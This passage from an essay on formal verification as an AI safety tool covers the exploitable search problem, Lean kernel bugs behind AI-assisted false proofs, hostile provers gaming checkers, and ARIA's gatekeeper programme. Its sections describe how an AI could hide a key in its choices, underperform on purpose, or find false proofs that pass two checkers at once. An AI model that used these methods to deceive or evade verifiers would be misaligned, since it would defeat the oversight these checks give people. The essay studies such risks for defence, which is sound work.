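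To prove the property, a verifier can treat two copies of the program, with the same public input and different secrets, as one larger program. The invariant is that both copies are always at the same instruction. In `power` it fails at the line `if bit = 1`, because one copy may enter the branch while the other skips it. Replacing the branch with arithmetic removes the difference:

```
product = result * g mod n
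result  = bit * product + (1 - bit) * result
```

Each pass now executes the same instructions whatever the bit is. A compiler may turn the arithmetic back into a branch, so it is safest to prove the property for the compiled code. The proof also assumes that the time an instruction takes doesn't depend on secret numbers, which isn't true of every processor. The *Granite* project addresses that assumption by describing what each instruction may leak.

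### Exploitable search

A constant-time proof closes the timing channel, but a hostile author may have other ways to leak secrets. For example, an encryption routine that has to choose random numbers could choose ones that look random but encode part of the key for an accomplice. Every message would still decrypt correctly.

Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving described the general difficulty in 2025 as the exploitable search problem. If several solutions earn the same reward, an AI system can choose among them, and over time it may use those choices to pursue an aim of its own. UK AISI, which lists the problem in its research agenda, gives two examples: creating openings for later attacks and leaving hidden messages that later misbehaviour could use. Individual choices may look harmless, but an agent that can pick any of 1,024 equally good programs can encode 10 bits of information in its choice,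 so 26 such choices are enough to encode a 256-bit key.

A solution would prevent the system from steering its choices towards any hidden aim. UK AISI considers limiting the system's freedom by requiring each answer to have a particular hash value, but the system could reword its answer until the hash fits. If one text in 1,024 has the right hash, that takes about 1,024 attempts. The restriction would have to limit the choices that matter rather than the wording. For code, a trusted program could rename the variables and standardise the layout, but the system would still have chosen the algorithm.

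UK AISI also asks whether one could prove that a system makes no use of its freedom to choose among solutions. Such a proof would have to cover how the AI system makes its choices, not only the software it writes. Another open question is how to stop a system from deliberately underperforming so that people restrict it too little.

### Scalable Formal Oversight

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* proposes formal verification as a way to use AI systems that may be hostile. Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for a family of ideas that use formal methods to contain AI. People specify what the AI's code must do, and the AI has to prove that its code complies.

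The proposal lists three flaws in its own approach. Code can meet every stated safety condition and still be dangerous in a way that nobody specified, or that nobody could specify formally, such as by displaying text that manipulates readers. A very capable AI might also find and exploit a fault in the verifier. And many tasks where people want safety guarantees don't involve writing code.

In reply, the proposal argues that the method has two advantages over other approaches to AI safety. It doesn't depend on how the model works, since it is "about the box, not the monster you put in it". And once people have stated a safety condition formally, its reliability depends on the formal method, not on statistics about the model's behaviour. To deal with faulty verifiers, the proposal calls for research on attack-resistant verifiers and sandboxes, including attempts to make Lean accept a proof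 of a false statement.

These replies don't remove the first flaw, as the proposal acknowledges. It calls specification the root problem, says nobody has "even remotely solved" it, and considers the whole programme unlikely to work without better specification tools. The claim that the method is independent of the model holds only if people write the specification, or at least understand it well enough to correct it. If the model writes it, as in the study by Qian and colleagues, the safeguard depends partly on the model it is meant to constrain.

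One reader objected that better tools would only move the problem, because no check inside the formal system can settle whether a specification captures what people want. The proposal's author agreed. Tools such as mutants and test pairs can still help, but they also depend on what people think to ask.

Another reader worried that the research would make possibly hostile agents better programmers. The author shared the concern but expected AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years anyway, and was unsure whether it would be any good at formal methods by then. The proofs about the 123 libraries and Signal have since removed much of that uncertainty.

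### Naming the property

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of a program they verified. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but thinks the phrase now covers too many different claims.

The phrase "formally verified" used to be more informative. When researchers called CompCert or seL4 verified, readers could assume that the property was serious, because the proof had taken years and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Other experts then reviewed the work and built on it. AI has removed the effort that made the phrase meaningful. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine.

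Keles contrasts a proof with a bug report, which a person can check by running the program on the one input it describes. A proof makes a claim about every input, and a mistake in a definition, a machine model or the prover can undermine the whole claim.

For some software, "correct" has no single meaning. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine must do, but whether a seat is good depends on taste and on who sits in it. A developer can prove particular facts about an interface, such as that every button responds, without proving that the interface is right.

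Under Keles's rule, lean-zip would be described as a library for which decompression provably reverses compression, and the 239 test programs as provably exiting normally on inputs under 64 MB. These descriptions don't show what the proofs leave out, so Keles also wants every announcement to list what the proof assumes and what remains unproved. Keles credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with doing this for the 123 libraries and for Signal.

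## A false disproof that two proof checkers accepted

Keles lists the prover among the things that can undermine a proof, and in July 2026 two checkers for Lean accepted a proof of something false. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI's help. The conjecture is about a procedure that starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Nobody has found one that doesn't, so a disproof would have been major news.

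Kumar's file contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, whose fuzzing had exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime, reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault as issue #14576. The developers had a repair ready an hour later, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Joachim Breitner reviewed and improved the repair, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

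### Why one contradiction is enough

The contradiction had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture, and Kumar's file could have used it to "prove" anything else. Suppose a checker accepts both a statement P and its opposite, "not P", and let Q be any statement at all:

1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true.
2. P is false, so if "P or Q" is true, Q must be true.

A contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including the Collatz conjecture, its negation, and the claim that a routine which always returns an empty list sorts every list correctly. An agent that finds one contradiction the checker accepts can therefore prove any program correct against any specification. Careful specifications protect people from an agent that looks for loopholes in the requirement, but they don't help if the checker accepts a contradiction.

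### What the two programs failed to check

Lean lets users define their own data types, including nested ones, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts a nested definition into a simpler one before checking it. Sometimes the conversion dropped an argument whose type the kernel had not yet checked. Nanoda did check such arguments, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression read one field of a record, nanoda didn't verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, so only older copies of nanoda accepted the disproof.

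De Moura classifies the kernel's fault as a mistake in the implementation, not in Lean's logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write checkers, describes the kernel as an implementation of that logic. The logic's rules already required the argument to have the right type, but the kernel did not enforce this requirement. Adding the check did not invalidate any valid proofs. Anyone who doubts an older theorem can recheck its proof with the repaired kernel.

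A fault in the logic would be much worse, because every checker that followed the rules correctly would accept the resulting contradiction. Gottlob Frege's foundations for arithmetic had such a fault, because they allowed a set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Bertrand Russell noticed in 1901 that this set would have to both contain itself and not contain itself. The rules had to change, because more careful checking could not have removed the contradiction.

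### Whether it was chance

Faults in two separately written programs came to light within about a week of each other. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that models strong enough to find the kernel's fault had just become available. There is some support for this. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published the disproof, the Lean developers repaired a different kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release note for version 4.32.1 (2026).

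The timing could be a coincidence, but the proof is unlikely to be an honest mistake. Such a mistake would have had to hit obscure gaps in two different checkers, and de Moura describes the proof as built to fit both. It is unclear how the model came to use nanoda's gap. If it had read the report, publishing a repair also helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it. If it found the gap by itself, even users with the latest version could have been exposed a few weeks earlier.

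### What a second checker adds

The usual argument for a second checker is that both would have to fail on the same proof. For a given false proof and two checkers A and B:

```
Pr[both accept] = Pr[A accepts] · Pr[B accepts, given that A accepts]
```

Suppose checkers A and B each accept one false proof in 10,000. If their faults are independent, only one false proof in 100 million gets past both. If B's author copied the faulty code from A, B accepts every false proof that A accepts, so running B adds nothing. Even if B accepts only a tenth of the false proofs that A accepts, one in 100,000 gets past both, a thousand times as many as with independent faults.

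The checkers for Lean are only partly independent. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a third checker, had the July fault too, because its treatment of these definitions is a translation of the official kernel's code. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), dated 21 August, describe further faults, including one that got past nanoda:

| Fault in the official kernel | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
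| It left some arguments in nested definitions unchecked (July) | The older version accepted the disproof because of its own, unrelated gap |
| It chained earlier comparisons, so its verdict on whether two expressions were equal depended on what it had compared before | Rejected both false proofs |
| It misjudged whether some expressions were logical statements | Accepted the false proof |
| A 32-bit counter in the memory manager could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Unaffected, because nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime |

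Programs can share faults even if nobody copies code. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Shared libraries are another common cause. Lean uses a library called GMP for very large whole numbers, and older versions of GMP had bugs that could make Lean accept wrong results. A checker written in another language doesn't protect against such a bug if it also uses GMP.

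Independence also isn't enough if the prover is searching for a false proof that both checkers will accept. If a random false proof has a one in 100 million chance of passing both, a prover that submitted 500 million of them would have a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. A cleverer prover would attack the checkers one at a time. If it takes about 10,000 attempts to find a trick that fools each checker, and the two tricks fit into one proof, the prover needs about 20,000 attempts instead of 100 million, because the attempts add instead of multiplying. An attacker who can guess an authentication code one byte at a time has the same advantage.

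The two tricks can't always be combined, because each checker will normally reject a step designed to fool the other. But the July fault could be combined with unrelated faults in an external checker, according to Lean's release note for version 4.32.2 (2026).

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. This is reasonable, but the protection is weaker than multiplying the two checkers' chances of failure suggests, because a second checker helps against a determined prover mainly if it has no fault that the prover can find.

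### Checkers built for honest users

Before the Collatz episode, Max von Hippel and Quinn Dougherty had argued that proof assistants can't withstand hostile provers. People developed these tools for colleagues who make honest mistakes while trying to prove true theorems. An AI system rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof has a reason to look for faults in the checker. Von Hippel and Dougherty show how to prove that 1 + 1 = 3 in ACL2, an older proof assistant, by using a setting that makes it trust whatever code the user supplies. Someone might read such a proof closely if it came from a colleague, but nobody can closely read millions of lines from a model.

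They see a similar danger in Lean's metaprogramming, which lets a source file contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. They also counted 83 bug reports of contradictions proved in Agda, another proof assistant, nine of which were still open. They couldn't name a case of a model misleading someone with such a proof, but they expect the danger to grow.

Some of Lean's tools assume that proofs are written in good faith. *AXLE (2026)*, which describes a cloud service for working with Lean proofs, explains that the service's fast check assumes the kernel has already accepted every definition in a file. If the file has bypassed the kernel, the check will accept a proof of a contradiction. The paper recommends that anyone with untrusted proofs also use a strict checker such as lean4checker, which runs everything through the kernel again from a clean start.

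One reply to von Hippel and Dougherty was that Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort, not from any fundamental difficulty. The developers have since put in a good deal of that effort. They haven't restricted metaprogramming, which some people suggested doing after the disproof. De Moura calls such a restriction misguided, because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs on its own, in a separate process.

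Hulin's fault shows the value of that separation, because a hostile program could exploit it only while running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest, was not vulnerable. But comparator couldn't stop Kumar's disproof, because the trick was in the proof itself. According to Lean's later summary of the repairs, several of the summer's faults survive when a proof is exported, so they also affect comparator unless the user adds an external checker such as nanoda. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default.

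Daniel Selsam of OpenAI also helped the developers search their own kernel with an AI model that specialises in cybersecurity, and it found several more programming mistakes. De Moura reported on 1 August that all of them had been repaired and that nanoda had caught every one. The search continued into August, when an OpenAI agent used the fault in the chained comparisons to construct two different false proofs.

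The developers' record supports both sides of the argument. They repaired the faults quickly and made the kernel stricter. But a few weeks of searching had turned up a series of faults in a program that mathematicians had relied on for years, and nobody knows how many are left. Faults outside the kernel matter too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a few nonsensical lines that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The lines exploited a fault in a function that extracts parts of a text. Trail of Bits, a security company, had found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

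### Defences and what they can catch

Many bad proofs don't depend on a kernel fault, since an agent may instead change the statement it has to prove or assume a convenient axiom. Comparator detects changed statements by checking that the theorem matches the one in a file the user trusts. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* addresses added axioms with a check for anything beyond Lean's standard ones. Neither check would detect a fault like the July one, because the statement can match and the kernel accepts the false step as valid, so there is no extra axiom to list.

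The Lean developers test kernels on a site called the Kernel Arena, which gives each checker a set of good and bad proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports that an experimental variant of nanoda rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of 102 good ones. Such tests cover only faults somebody has thought of. For example, the developers added the July exploit to the collection after it happened.

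Lawrence Paulson (2026), who originally developed Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* for putting less in the kernel. Isabelle's kernel has only a few basic rules. Code outside the kernel uses these rules to build definitions of data types and recursive functions, so a mistake in that code can't create a contradiction. Lean handles such definitions in its kernel, where the July fault was. Paulson admits that deriving everything from basic rules is extremely tedious, and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

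Paulson also doubts that complete proofs are worth storing for other programs to check. Two days before de Moura's report, Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Nanoda has since caught several, although people and AI systems discovered those errors by looking for faults, not through nanoda. Storing a proof also allows it to be checked in a separate process, away from any hostile program in its source. De Moura calls this separation one of the main advantages of proof terms, the expressions that the kernel checks.

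A checker that has been proved correct offers stronger protection, because it doesn't depend on luck or on the prover's honesty. Paulson names Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to do the same for Lean, but its proof of consistency doesn't yet cover the kind of definition involved in the July incident. De Moura expects that trying to finish that part would have exposed the fault.

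Such a proof has to start from some assumption, because no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. The proof can assume that set theory, which mathematicians have relied on for about a century, is free of contradictions, and show that the checker then never accepts a false theorem. This covers faults in Lean's logic as well as in the program. The compiler and hardware used to run the checker still have to be trusted.

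### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

Lean had two checkers with such proofs, con-leche and con-ron, before its most prominent test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean. Although no human had read the whole proof, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, declared their "full confidence" in it a day later, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported.

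The communities applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

The one-line statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented a rebuild on an isolated machine that matched all of the more than 61.5 billion bytes in the original proof file. Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that the theorem was the one in Mathlib.

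For the last test, the communities ran the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other developers. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. The joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), adds that the checkers read an export containing only the proof, so no program hidden in the source could interfere.

Press reports mostly stressed the number of checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. But two checkers had failed together in July, and again on one of the August proofs, so the number of checkers is weaker evidence than it seems. The proofs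 about con-leche and con-ron give better reason for confidence, because they rule out a false theorem however hard the prover searched for one.

The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that no human understands the proof yet. This matters to mathematicians, who want to learn why the hypothesis is true, but much less to someone who only needs a program to work. Buzzard's first test is harder to meet for software, because Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line long and experts had agreed on it in advance, while the specifications and machine descriptions behind the Signal proofs run to about 26,000 lines.

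## A public programme to demand guarantees from AI, and its change of aim

The machine descriptions behind the Signal proofs cover a processor and an operating system. An AI system that runs a power grid or orders a hospital's medicines also affects things outside the computer, so proving that it does no harm requires a description of those things too. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research for the British government, set out to make such proofs possible through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that runs until the end of 2027. In 2026 ARIA chose cybersecurity as the programme's first target instead.

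### The gatekeeper

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) proposed that people and advanced AI systems together build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of what another AI does. ARIA (2025) says the gatekeeper's job is to identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. The first uses were to be in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

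David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, and colleagues described the general design in a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

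Write M for the world model, C for the system that chooses the actions, and ε for the largest risk that people will accept. The claim to prove is:

```
Pr_M[harm, if C is in control] ≤ ε
```

SampCert's theorems also concern probabilities, but those of a program's outputs. Here the harm is an event such as a blackout, and the subscript M means that the probability is calculated inside the model. To get from there to the real risk, let G stand for "the world behaves as M describes, in every respect that affects the harm". Then:

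```
Pr[harm] = Pr[G]·Pr[harm | G] + Pr[not G]·Pr[harm | not G]
         ≤ ε + Pr[not G]
```

The proof supplies only ε. Estimating the chance that the model M is wrong requires evidence and judgement, because no theorem about M can show that it matches the world.

### A proved risk of one in a million

Suppose an AI system orders a drug for a hospital that has 20 boxes in stock, and the harm is running out. In the world model, the stock rises by one box each day with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3, and storage space is unlimited. The proof gives each stock level x a danger score of 2^(−x). If the hospital has x boxes today, the expected score tomorrow is:

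```
2/3 · 2^−(x+1)  +  1/3 · 2^−(x−1)  =  2^−x · (1/3 + 2/3)  =  2^−x
```

The average score therefore stays at its starting value of 2^−20. The score is never negative, and it is 1 if the stock has reached zero (where the calculation stops). The average score on any day is thus at least the probability that the stock has run out by then. So the probability that the hospital ever runs out is at most 2^−20, just under one in a million.

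Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that deliveries are less reliable than the model assumes, and the stock is as likely to fall as to rise. A stock that moves this way is certain to run out eventually. The real risk is:

```
0.99 · 0.00000095  +  0.01 · 1  ≈  0.010001
```

The real risk of a shortage is 1 per cent, about 10,000 times the proved bound. Starting with 40 boxes would reduce the proved bound to less than one in a trillion but leave the real risk unchanged. Only better evidence about deliveries, or a system that can cope with worse deliveries, would reduce the real risk. Even if the wrong model led to a shortage in only one case in a thousand, it would add a risk ten times the proved bound.

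Wrong starting data weaken the bound in a similar way. If half of the 20 boxes have expired, the bound for the remaining ten is 2^−10, or about one in a thousand.

The hospital can guard against some errors by using a more cautious model, which gives a range for the daily probability instead of one value. The same proof already covers every probability of a rise from 2/3 upwards, since the expected score then stays the same or falls. Covering lower values requires a different score and gives a weaker bound:

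| Lowest daily chance of a rise that the model allows | Proved bound on running out, from 20 boxes |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 in a million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.55 | 1 in 55 |
| 0.5 | none |

A wide range makes the model more likely to be right, but one that includes every plausible supplier may make the theorem too weak to be useful.

### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

With Necula's proof-carrying code, people don't have to trust whoever finds the proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends that idea from machine code to the actions of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). No system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and one proof checker cited in the paper has only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore demand a proof of safety from a system whose aims they don't know, and act on its advice only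 if a checker accepts the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the same argument.

Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the chip's specification. They also propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks for compliance before a device acts. A terrorist who wanted to make and spread a virus would face such checks in the software that designs it, the machine that synthesises its DNA, and the drones that carry it.

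A faulty checker may still accept a falsehood, as happened with the Collatz disproof, but the specifications are a bigger problem. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a thief who logs in with a stolen password would not violate that specification.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification, though useful for software, won't provide strong guarantees about the physical world in the near future. No deployed physical system has such a guarantee. Makers of drones and self-driving cars would profit greatly from a proof that their products can't crash, so if such proofs were at all practical, Dickson would expect some to exist already.

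Dickson's closest example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified the onboard software, but their guarantee didn't cover the landing or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so about 80 per cent of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

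The physical world is also too complicated to model fully. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate starting data. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

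Dickson expects AI to help much more with proofs than with models. The results of 2026 fit that prediction so far, since the proofs about the 123 libraries and Signal rely on processors whose designers had already written down the rules, which nobody has done for the human body.

A buyer also has to know that the machine they receive matches the one described in the proof. Software is easy to compare, because anyone can hash a compiled program. But a physical device may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden component, and Dickson thinks only intensive, continuing inspection could rule these out.

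### Building things so that proofs are possible

Advocates reply that engineers can design systems with proof in mind and don't have to prove things about existing ones. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily. AI would discover a useful algorithm, perhaps inside a network, and then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof.

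The same approach can simplify the claim. One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the one on offer, which included DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. For such a machine, the theorem could be:

```
for every order s: if the machine makes s, then s contains no listed sequence
```

Proving this requires a model of the synthesiser, but not of a human body. The theorem is useful, and something like it looks achievable, at least for the machine's control software. But it replaces a bound on harm with a rule about what the machine does. The theorem doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, and biologists still have to decide what the list includes. The reply therefore works for narrow rules, but leaves out most of what Dickson said was impossible.

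An earlier project protected physical machines in this limited way. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, describes HACMS, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. It produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers couldn't break, including software for a manned helicopter. The proofs made the helicopter harder to hack, but didn't show that it would never crash.

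### Why ARIA dropped the gatekeeper

ARIA had planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. It set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for applications, but then cancelled the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded expectations, and that many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the grant. The money went to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

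Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason in the programme's new thesis of May 2026. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that gatekeepers worked and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through them. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. ARIA's programme page for *Safeguarded AI* adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to pass through it, and anyone with an open copy of an equally capable model can run it without one.

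Neither reason concerns world models, and ARIA didn't announce that they had proved too hard to build, so its change of plan doesn't confirm Dickson's objections. But ARIA chose a first target where those objections matter least. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), concentrates on "pure cyber" attacks, which consist entirely of sending bits to a machine. In principle, people can describe everything the machine might do in response, so the world model only has to describe the machine, like the models in the proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries.

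That choice excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' products, or measure physical effects such as power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of that cost. Attackers who could no longer exploit bugs might also turn to the excluded methods. ARIA argues that defenders could then concentrate on those.

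### What the programme funds now

Physical systems remain a later goal in the new thesis. A specification may still be a bound on harm relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing. This comparison is sensible because a hospital can also run out of a drug when people do the ordering. For planning tools, Ammann describes the guarantees as "relative to a formal model", which is what the subscript M means.

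Much of the theoretical work in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* aims to describe more of the world, using a common language for models that combine physical processes, chance, software and neural networks, including cases where nobody knows the exact probabilities. The programme's list of grants has 22 theory projects, seven of which have closed. One project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, studies supermartingale certificates, the general form of the danger score in the drug example. Nobody can simply guess a formula for the score of a realistic system, but an AI system can train a neural network to calculate one. A small, trusted checker then has to confirm that the expected score never rises.

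Other teams are working on a database that can refuse new entries that lack a valid proof, on ways for people to review specifications, and on who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Ammann also wants monitors that compare the world with the model while a system is running. In the drug example, the model predicts about 67 rises in the first 100 days. If rises and falls are equally likely, there will be about 50, and a monitor would usually detect the difference. By then the hospital would have run out of the drug in about 5 per cent of cases. A monitor therefore helps against errors that show up gradually, but not against a supplier that suddenly closes.

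ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which increasingly connect over the internet. Under the call's rules, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component, a separate team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

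The programme includes attackers because, according to the call, the specification may be incomplete, the list of expected attacks may omit a real one, and the trusted base may rest on assumptions that fail in use. The attackers can watch the whole development but cannot belong to the organisation that does the proving. This is a harder test than DeepMind's for Signal, which used two bugs the team already knew about.

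Under the call, work was due to start on 1 September 2026, so the first cycle should have ended in late October. As of 23 November, ARIA's programme page reported no results from the eight projects, but it did report progress on an earlier project about drug supply chains, led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled supply chains mathematically, and identified the most promising uses for the programme's methods. It is now working with companies to build and test tools, but ARIA mentions no proved bound on the risk of a shortage.
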